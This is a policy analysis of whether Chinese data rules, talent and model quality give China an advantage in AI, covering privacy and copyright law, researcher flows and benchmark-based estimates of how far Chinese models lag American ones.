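Chinese rules have helped companies that do AI work for the police but slowed the launch of public chatbots. China adopted a privacy law and a data security law in 2021 and detailed rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in 2023, so the assumption that its rules are lax is out of date. Most of these rules concern data gathered in China. The only Western data relevant here is foreign web text and books.

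### What police data did for face recognition firms

The best evidence for the old assumption comes from face recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese firms that won contracts from the police and other public security agencies. Such a contract may give a firm access to street video that its competitors can't buy. The firm can then reuse the video, or algorithms trained on it, in products for shops. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

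The researchers compared only firms that had won a public security contract. Comparing them with firms that had none would show little about the effect of data, because better firms win more contracts, and a contract brings money and connections as well as data. The researchers called a firm's first contract "data-rich" if the prefecture, a unit of local government, had more surveillance cameras per head than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then counted each firm's new software products, which must be registered with a ministry in China, and tested whether output rose more after a data-rich contract than after a data-scarce one.

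Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 commercial products beyond the general trend, compared with about 5.8 for firms with data-scarce contracts. The 1.9-product difference is 20.2% of what firms had typically released before their first contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%, so the extra state work did not crowd out commercial work. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

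Beraja and colleagues did not see what footage each firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Their estimate of the difference is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.9 products, and a count of products is a poor measure of their quality. Still, the design is careful, and the result is stronger evidence than an anecdote. It supports a narrower claim than Lee's because the valuable data belonged to the state, and only firms with the right contracts could use them.

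### Privacy law since 2021

The contracts in the study date from 2013 to 2019, before China's current data protection law took effect. The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) has, since November 2021, required companies to have a person's consent, or another ground from a fixed list, to process that person's data. It allows companies and agencies to use images from public cameras only for public security, unless each person separately agrees to another use.

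A firm that trained shop software on police video today would therefore probably break the law. It is less clear whether the firm could reuse an algorithm it had trained for the police, because the article covers images and identifying information but doesn't mention algorithms. China's 2025 rules on face recognition also exempt research and algorithm training, although the general privacy law still applies to both.

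Chinese regulators punish private companies. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), partly for collecting facial data illegally, according to Caixin Global's *Four Chinese Laws That Can Help People Protect Their Personal Information* (2022). Outsiders are much less likely to find out what a police contractor does with its video, since neither the police nor the contractor has a reason to publish that information.

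### Getting a chatbot approved

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed that training data and AI outputs both had to be "true and accurate". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle, since chatbots make mistakes. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) noted that the final measures, which took effect that August, were more tolerant of immature services. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translation in AGORA, 2023), developers must take "effective measures" to make training data more accurate, use data from lawful sources, respect copyright, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information.

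The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Developers don't have to follow them when doing research or selling a model only abroad. But a public-facing service that could influence opinion needs a security assessment and two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the generative AI service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to screen training data. The translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), describes a process with four main steps:

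1. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use the source.
2. After collecting, it samples the data again and applies the same limit.
3. It filters all the data with keywords, classifiers or human checks.
4. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must pass.

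The forbidden content includes pornography, incitement to terrorism, privacy violations and anything that harms the "national image". The list of blocked keywords must have at least 10,000 entries, and the developer should update it every week. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, and if the switch is in a menu, this must take no more than four clicks.

An earlier draft of the standard would have banned training on information blocked in China. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* considered this a big impediment because developers rely on sites such as Wikipedia. Under the final version, developers need only combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably". A source can be a single website or a whole open dataset, so a foreign newspaper's website might fail the 5% test while a huge web crawl that includes the same newspaper could pass. The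 developer would still have to filter out the forbidden articles but could use the rest of the crawl.

The standard is officially a recommendation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but regulators can use it to judge filings. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that helped draft the standard, so it probably demands little that a large developer can't do.

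Small companies have a harder time complying. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student founder and asked online vendors to prepare a filing. The vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). The application includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, and the review takes two to five months. A company that fails may have to start again, which can delay its launch by up to a year. Some cities give subsidies to companies that complete a filing, sometimes worth far more than the vendor's fee, but many restrict who can apply.

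The number of approved generative AI services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026. Another 955 applications built on approved models had been registered separately with local offices.

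These figures leave out rejected applications and products that nobody tried to launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that scholars disagree about whether the system is only a registry or in effect a licence. Vendors promise refunds if regulators reject an application, which suggests that the system works like a licence for small companies.

The same system protects Chinese developers from foreign competition at home. Foreign developers have generally not sought approval, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Alibaba and ByteDance can therefore attract Chinese users and collect their conversations without having to beat ChatGPT.

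Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. This probably costs a large company little. The labels may even help developers keep machine-written text out of their training data.

### Data that can't easily leave

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is mainly about risks to the state. Companies that hold "important data", which officials define for each sector, must put people in charge of security, assess risks regularly and report to the authorities, as the National Law Review explains. They also face special rules when they send such data abroad.

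China relaxed its data export rules in March 2024. A company can now usually send ordinary personal data abroad without a special procedure if the data covers fewer than 100,000 people a year. It needs a government security assessment to send data on more than a million people, or to send "important data". Critical infrastructure operators face stricter rules.

China's limits on sending data abroad can help Chinese firms compete with foreign ones such as Tesla. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send driving video abroad for training, while the US government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla had to rely partly on public videos of Chinese streets. Chinese carmakers can train in China on video from their customers' cars.

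Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing had "significantly overshot" on security, so much that its rules were working against its own goal of more data trade.

### Beijing's attempt to build a data market

Chinese companies do not share their data freely, which is why the state has spent six years trying to get them to trade it. In Computer Weekly's *What Western companies misunderstand about China's AI strategy*, the former Alibaba executive Sharon Gai writes that China treats data more like a shared national resource than a company's private property. This common view describes what Beijing wants better than what Chinese companies do.

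China's effort to give companies access to data began in 2020, when the State Council named data as a factor of production, or basic input to business, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. By doing so, the government took responsibility for that access, much as it maintains land registries and regulates banks. In 2023 it created the National Data Administration to run the programme.

Schaefer described several problems that a data market has to solve. A company that wants to buy records of shipping container movements, for example, doesn't know where to look or what a fair price would be, and it can't easily check whether the seller has the right to sell them. A start-up whose only valuable asset is its data can't borrow against it, because a bank doesn't know how much it could sell the data for.

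The government has tried to fix each of these problems. Local governments have set up data exchanges in cities such as Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen, where companies can browse datasets. Shenzhen is testing a register of who may use which data, and an appraisal association has published guidance on valuing data. State banks have begun to accept data as collateral. In one pilot in August 2024, the Chongqing branch of Huaxia Bank lent 1.3 million yuan (about $180,000) to a company after a data exchange certified the value of its data.

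So far the exchanges have disappointed. State-owned companies list most of the datasets, which Schaefer took as a sign that private firms aren't very interested. One reason is that a shopping company's records are worth most to its competitors, and it doesn't want to sell to them. Buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may not need to pay. A register of ownership solves neither problem. The loan in Chongqing shows that a bank can lend against data, but the sum is tiny by the standards of AI companies.

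Government data may be more promising. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then the premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the data in China. The agencies don't compete with the companies that want this data, and some of their records, such as weather or medical ones, have no private substitute. Schaefer cited Transport for London, which released live travel data that developers used to build 600 apps. China's Data Security Law has a chapter on opening up government data, and in 2024 Beijing told agencies to release more data or license companies to run services with it. But officials have a reason to withhold data, since they can get into trouble for publishing a harmful dataset but usually not for publishing nothing.

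The National Data Administration has also chosen seven cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, as centres for data labelling, where people add the descriptions and answers that some AI systems learn from. The state is paying for work that developers clearly need. Agencies and companies responded to the campaign, producing an official total of about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" by mid-2026, but that total doesn't show how many developers used the datasets or whether their models improved.

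### Copyright in China, America and Europe

American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted works without permission. Judges decide what qualifies case by case, weighing factors such as how much the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors lacked good evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. In February 2025 another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor Westlaw.

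European Union law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Chinese copyright law is stricter on paper than American law, because it has no equally open-ended fair use test and no specific exception for data mining. The data-screening standard also forbids developers to infringe copyright or collect pages whose owners have blocked crawlers. But the known penalties have been small. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou awarded 30,000 yuan against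 a platform whose users had trained and shared models that generated pictures of the same character. The Hangzhou courts were fairly tolerant of training itself, but neither case settled whether a developer needs permission to train on a protected work.

DeepSeek used 860,000 English e-books from Anna's Archive. At $3,000 each, the rate in Anthropic's settlement, they would cost about $2.6 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because the settlement covered only some of the books Anthropic had downloaded, but no Chinese court has imposed anything close to that on an AI developer for its training data.

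### Privacy in China, America and Europe

Chinese privacy law is closer to Europe's than to America's. The United States relies mainly on state laws and rules for particular fields, such as health. Some state laws are strict. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under an Illinois law after it used face recognition on users' photos without proper consent.

Chinese law is stricter than Europe's in one respect. A European company can sometimes process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's. Meta relied on this when it began training on European adults' public posts in 2025. China's privacy law has no such general ground, but it lets companies make reasonable use of information that people have already made public. The screening standard seems stricter still, since it calls for consent before a developer trains on personal information.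 No developer could get consent from everyone named in a web crawl, so developers presumably rely on the exception for public information or hope that regulators won't enforce the consent rule.

### Where Chinese rules are looser, and where they are stricter

| Kind of AI | Chinese rules compared with American and European ones |
|---|---|
| Face recognition and other surveillance for the state | Looser in practice, because police collect more data and outsiders can rarely check how contractors use them |
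| Chatbots and image generators for the public | Stricter, because of political content rules and approval before launch |
| Training on copyrighted books and articles | Stricter than American law on paper, but much less risky in practice |
| Shopping, lending and delivery apps | Stricter than most American law and broadly similar to European law |
| Research, and models offered only abroad | Outside the generative AI measures, though privacy and copyright law still apply |
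| Driverless cars | Stricter on sending data abroad, which mostly hurts foreign companies |

The premise that lax rules give Chinese firms more data therefore holds best for surveillance, which has little to do with the language models central to today's rivalry. For those models, the most useful form of laxity is probably weak copyright enforcement, which helps Chinese developers get Western books more than any special Chinese data. The approval process takes a few months and costs a few thousand dollars in fees, but both are trivial for a company that spends millions on a single training run.

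## Does China have the engineers and researchers?

Lee's premise about talent has held up well. China trains far more scientists and engineers than the United States, and by 2025 more of the researchers with papers at the leading AI conference worked in China than in America. It is less clear that China has as many of the very best researchers as the United States.

Lee claimed that once the basic inventions exist, a large number of competent engineers is enough. Others think a few exceptional researchers decide the outcome, because one good new method can be worth more than a thousand well-run projects. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes this as an ongoing debate and takes no side. Lee's claim can be tested by counting graduates, but testing the other requires finding out where the top researchers are.

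### Graduates

In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and American universities about 500,000. These figures come from a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). The two countries award roughly the same number of these degrees per person, but the total matters more to a company hiring 500 engineers.

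China also leads in doctorates. CSET forecast in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produced more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers were growing faster. Nearly half of those who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States were not citizens, so some may leave.

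These totals count a thesis from a weak provincial university the same as one from Tsinghua in Beijing, and they include fields such as civil engineering. A more relevant count, by the research data company Digital Science, found 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Such counts usually rely on publications, so they probably miss many people at OpenAI or Anthropic who build models but seldom publish. Even so, hardly anyone disputes that China has the large, competent workforce Lee described.

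### Authors at the leading conference

The longest-running measure of top researchers is based on authors at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. For the 2019 and 2022 conferences, MacroPolo took a random sample of papers and looked up each author's career on LinkedIn and personal websites. It treated the country where a person earned their first degree as their country of origin. The samples were small, with 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022.

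MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the project. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which uses the career histories that authors enter on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions. Ma and Yang could trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

| Measure | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
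|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the rest come from Ma and Yang. MacroPolo originally put the 2022 workplace shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the two versions agree well enough.

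China's rise comes almost entirely from keeping its own graduates. If 57% of the authors trained in China and 69% of those stayed, the ones who stayed make up about 39% of all authors, while 41% of all authors work in China. By contrast, about two-thirds of the authors working in the United States came from elsewhere, because only 13% of all authors took their first degree there, although 89% of those stayed. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, but it still struggles to recruit foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). There was one American-trained author in China for every 30 Chinese-trained authors in the United States, compared with one for every 46 in 2022.

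The conference data have some weaknesses. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so its authors are now a less select group. Ma and Yang had to leave out the 60% of authors without a full career history, who may differ from the rest. The data also miss companies that keep their best work secret. Google was the top workplace in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025, but part of that change may be due to American companies publishing less.

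The figures also cover a broad group, roughly the top fifth of the field. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) looks separately at the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS picked for a talk in 2022, about the top 2%. It reports that the United States was "far and away" the leading place for this group to work. China has probably gained ground since then. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to AI World, though one prize is weak evidence.

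China has produced exceptional researchers. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and then worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he and his co-authors designed ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks. Their paper was the most cited of this century, according to *Nature*. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a think-tank study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever listed Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had listed an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

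A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire careers in China. A Chinese company can therefore build a strong language model with a staff that mostly trained at home.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a catalogue such as OpenAlex can easily merge two people's records. Zegart and Johnston list a Wenfeng Liang who moved back and forth between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has that name, but he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Other supposed DeepSeek authors are listed in Panama and at a children's hospital in Boston. Such errors exaggerate foreign experience. But OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing there, which exaggerates the home-grown share.

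DeepSeek also credits people who aren't researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

The data give some support to both claims about talent. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only 10 of them have no foreign experience on record, so foreign experience seems to be more common at the centre of DeepSeek than elsewhere in the company. The R1 paper lists 194 contributors, only 18 of them as "core". If those 18 worked out the method, DeepSeek needed a small group for that and well over a hundred other competent people to make it run.

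### The Chinese researchers who went to America

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang checked in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had moved to other countries. That is a very high retention rate after six years of political tension, visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed.

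But the ten who went to China were impressive. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot. If exceptional people decide the outcome, losing one researcher like Yang may matter more than keeping twenty who are good but not exceptional.

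American companies rely heavily on Chinese engineers and researchers who stayed in the United States. 凤凰网 reports that The Economist found 15% of GPT-5's contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and that a leaked list suggested half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China.

The 100 researchers had all moved to America by 2019, so they can't show what younger people are doing. Some well-known researchers have left America more recently, such as Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent to be its chief AI scientist. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student in Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them went back to China. The conference data suggest that the larger change is among people who never leave China.

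### New barriers on both sides

Ma and Yang say more Chinese researchers stay in China because its AI industry has more good jobs and because American visa rules have become stricter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science. In September 2026 the Trump administration was also proposing a $103,265 fee for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

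The proposed fee could strengthen the trend but can't explain it, because the trend was already visible in 2022. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute in Washington, argues that closing American universities to Chinese students would weaken the United States more than China. The conference figures fit that argument, since the United States gets most of its top researchers from abroad and China gets almost none.

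China has made it harder for its AI staff to leave. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Since 15 September, officials have been able to ban people from leaving if they suspect them of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

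InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays that second report, adds that officials became more worried after Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal.

The travel rules will probably keep some senior people in China, but they could also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might now leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. A researcher in California who is thinking of returning to China also has to consider that it may be hard to leave again.

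Knowledge that people pass on in person may suffer most. A researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called this the "tacit layer" in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). The researcher expected elite scientists and founders to keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less. The September rules make it less likely that the elite in China will keep moving, because they are the people Beijing most wants to keep.

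Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, and Chinese AI and chip firms have been giving engineers shares to keep them. Meta's offers are evidence that exceptional people matter most, because it could have hired hundreds of competent engineers for what it offered one of these researchers, though it may have overpaid.

### Dozens of laboratories

The number of Chinese companies that can build a good language model is strong evidence that China has many skilled engineers and researchers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, compared with three American companies at the frontier. Some of the Chinese companies had unlikely origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and other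 products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models.

In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Use on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, so these rankings don't prove that MiMo or LongCat is as good as the best American models. But LongCat suggests that more than a few dozen people in China know how to train a large model, because otherwise a food-delivery company would have had trouble hiring enough of them.

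Many company heads also trained in China. Of the heads of six prominent start-ups in Hangzhou, including DeepSeek, five graduated from local universities and one from Harvard, according to Weiru Chen, a business professor speaking on a panel described in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*.

Having so many laboratories also wastes effort. Ming Liao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told the same panel that China probably doesn't need so many language models, though whichever companies survive could be very strong. For now, a dozen teams solve the same problems separately and divide a limited supply of chips between them. But Gul sees an advantage in having so many companies, since one company's failure won't remove China from the race.

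### What Chinese researchers think they lack

Chinese researchers and executives rarely complain about a shortage of engineers. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng accepted that the world's top 50 AI researchers might not be in China, but hoped that DeepSeek could develop such people itself. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise very talented people. He said DeepSeek's own problem was access to advanced chips.

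At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the head of Qwen, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin's main reason was that American laboratories could devote far more computing power to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Yao Shunyu said at the same event that too few people in China were willing to take risks on entirely new approaches.

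Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of a New York Times article, mentions that China has difficulty giving young researchers the freedom and patience they need to become exceptional. *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an essay by Xi Chunying published by 虎嗅网, credits China with a huge engineering workforce that quickly turns research into products, and the United States with original research, advanced chips, capital and the ability to attract people from everywhere.

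In 2018, Lee similarly expected Chinese engineers to build AI products without disrupting AI. The complaints are partly self-serving, since an executive would rather blame chips than the company's own staff, and partly about habits, which can change faster than a university system. R1 appeared six months after Liang's interview, and its training method was original enough for labs elsewhere to study and copy.

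### If AI does the engineering

Lee's premise was right about the workforce, but it matters less now that coding agents write much of the software that engineers used to write and can also run experiments and report the results. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on programming and 40 on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting them. A laboratory that doubles its programming capacity by hiring more engineers finishes in 70 days.

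If the laboratory gets agents that make programming ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, only 6 of them spent programming. Doubling the programming capacity would then save just 3 days, or 6.5%, because the rest of the time depends on the researchers' judgement and the chips that run the experiments. The numbers are invented, and real engineers can't always divide a job so neatly. But whenever a tool speeds up one part of the work, adding people to that part saves less time than before.

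One reply is that Chinese engineers can use agents too. A country with more engineers would then have more people to direct agents and check their work. That helps only if there are enough agents for them to direct, and each agent uses computing power. The quality of the agents also matters. For this work, Chinese companies depend mainly on domestic models, or on American models that they use in breach of the providers' rules.

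A better reply is that most engineers don't work in AI laboratories. Lee was mainly interested in applying AI across industries, and a factory in Dongguan still needs people who understand its machines and can tell when an AI agent has made a mistake. Cheaper programming may even increase demand for such people, because projects that used to cost too much become worth doing. A large workforce could therefore keep much of its value for spreading AI through the economy, even as it becomes less useful for building the best model.

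Exceptional researchers are harder to replace with AI for now, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. If AI systems get better at that too, the rival claim about talent will weaken in the same way as Lee's. A laboratory could then expand its research capacity by adding chips, and a country short of chips could not compensate with more graduates.

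## How far behind are Chinese models, and is data the reason?

In 2018 Lee expected China to catch up with the United States by about 2023. By December 2026 it was close but had not caught up. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on one index, and other measurements during 2026 ranged from under two months to eight. A shortage of computing power explains the gap better than a shortage of Western text or user records, though records of professionals working with AI agents may be a partial exception.

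### How to count the months

Most estimates are backward-looking. They measure the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Nobody can observe that gap until they have caught up to that model. It can be much longer than the backward-looking gap if an American company has just jumped ahead.

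The backward-looking lag drops when a better Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score had not changed. A new American model has no effect on this lag, however good it is.

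Comparing release dates probably understates the American lead, because companies often hold models back for testing. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Chinese companies hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American safety testing takes longer, and that the true gap could be about a month longer than the gap between release dates.

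### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The US government has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, with AI models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

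p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding when the two are equal, 73% when ability is 1 higher than difficulty, and 88% when it is 2 higher. CAISI's software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

The formula implies that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. If the formula is right, one number per model is therefore enough to compare them.

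CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high (3 to the power 2.3). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 solves 10% of the time, about 58%. The two models should differ very little on tasks that V4 almost always solves.

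The results on individual benchmarks follow that pattern. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
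| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4's combined score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

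Both results can be accurate. In CAISI's tests, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and lost on the other five. A developer that mostly reports science and mathematics will therefore find a shorter lag than one that reports hacking and puzzles. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of the benchmarks were also not public, so V4 was unlikely to have trained on their answers.

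CAISI's method assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything by the same factor, which is plainly untrue of V4. Because V4's skills are so uneven, its combined score depends on how much each field counts. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Other reasonable weights would give a different lag.

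CAISI's evaluation also has smaller problems. It estimated V4's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them. It also limited how many tokens a model could use on each long task, which makes the comparison fair but may penalise a model that needs more attempts. Outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips. But its report was partly favourable to V4, which it found cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

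CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the exercise for a model that Z.ai released on 16 June. It put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Some of the apparent progress since V4 may come from a change in the tests, because the new results included no abstract reasoning. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4. Z.ai had described its model's coding as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 scored 61% on the same benchmark.

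### Why other indexes give other answers

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides the longest series on the gap. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, which shortens the lags a little.

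This series ends in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. This is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Gaining 8 points would take seven months at the usual American pace of 14 points a year, but the lag in months differs because American scores rise in jumps.

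Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, shows how much the measured lag depends on the index. The company Artificial Analysis publishes two of the indexes below. scaling01 calculated the lags in the first and third rows, and Raschka calculated the one in the second.

| Index | What it is for | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Comparing new models, mostly on agent and short coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
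| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Comparing models over several years | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | General ability, allowing for how hard each benchmark is | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

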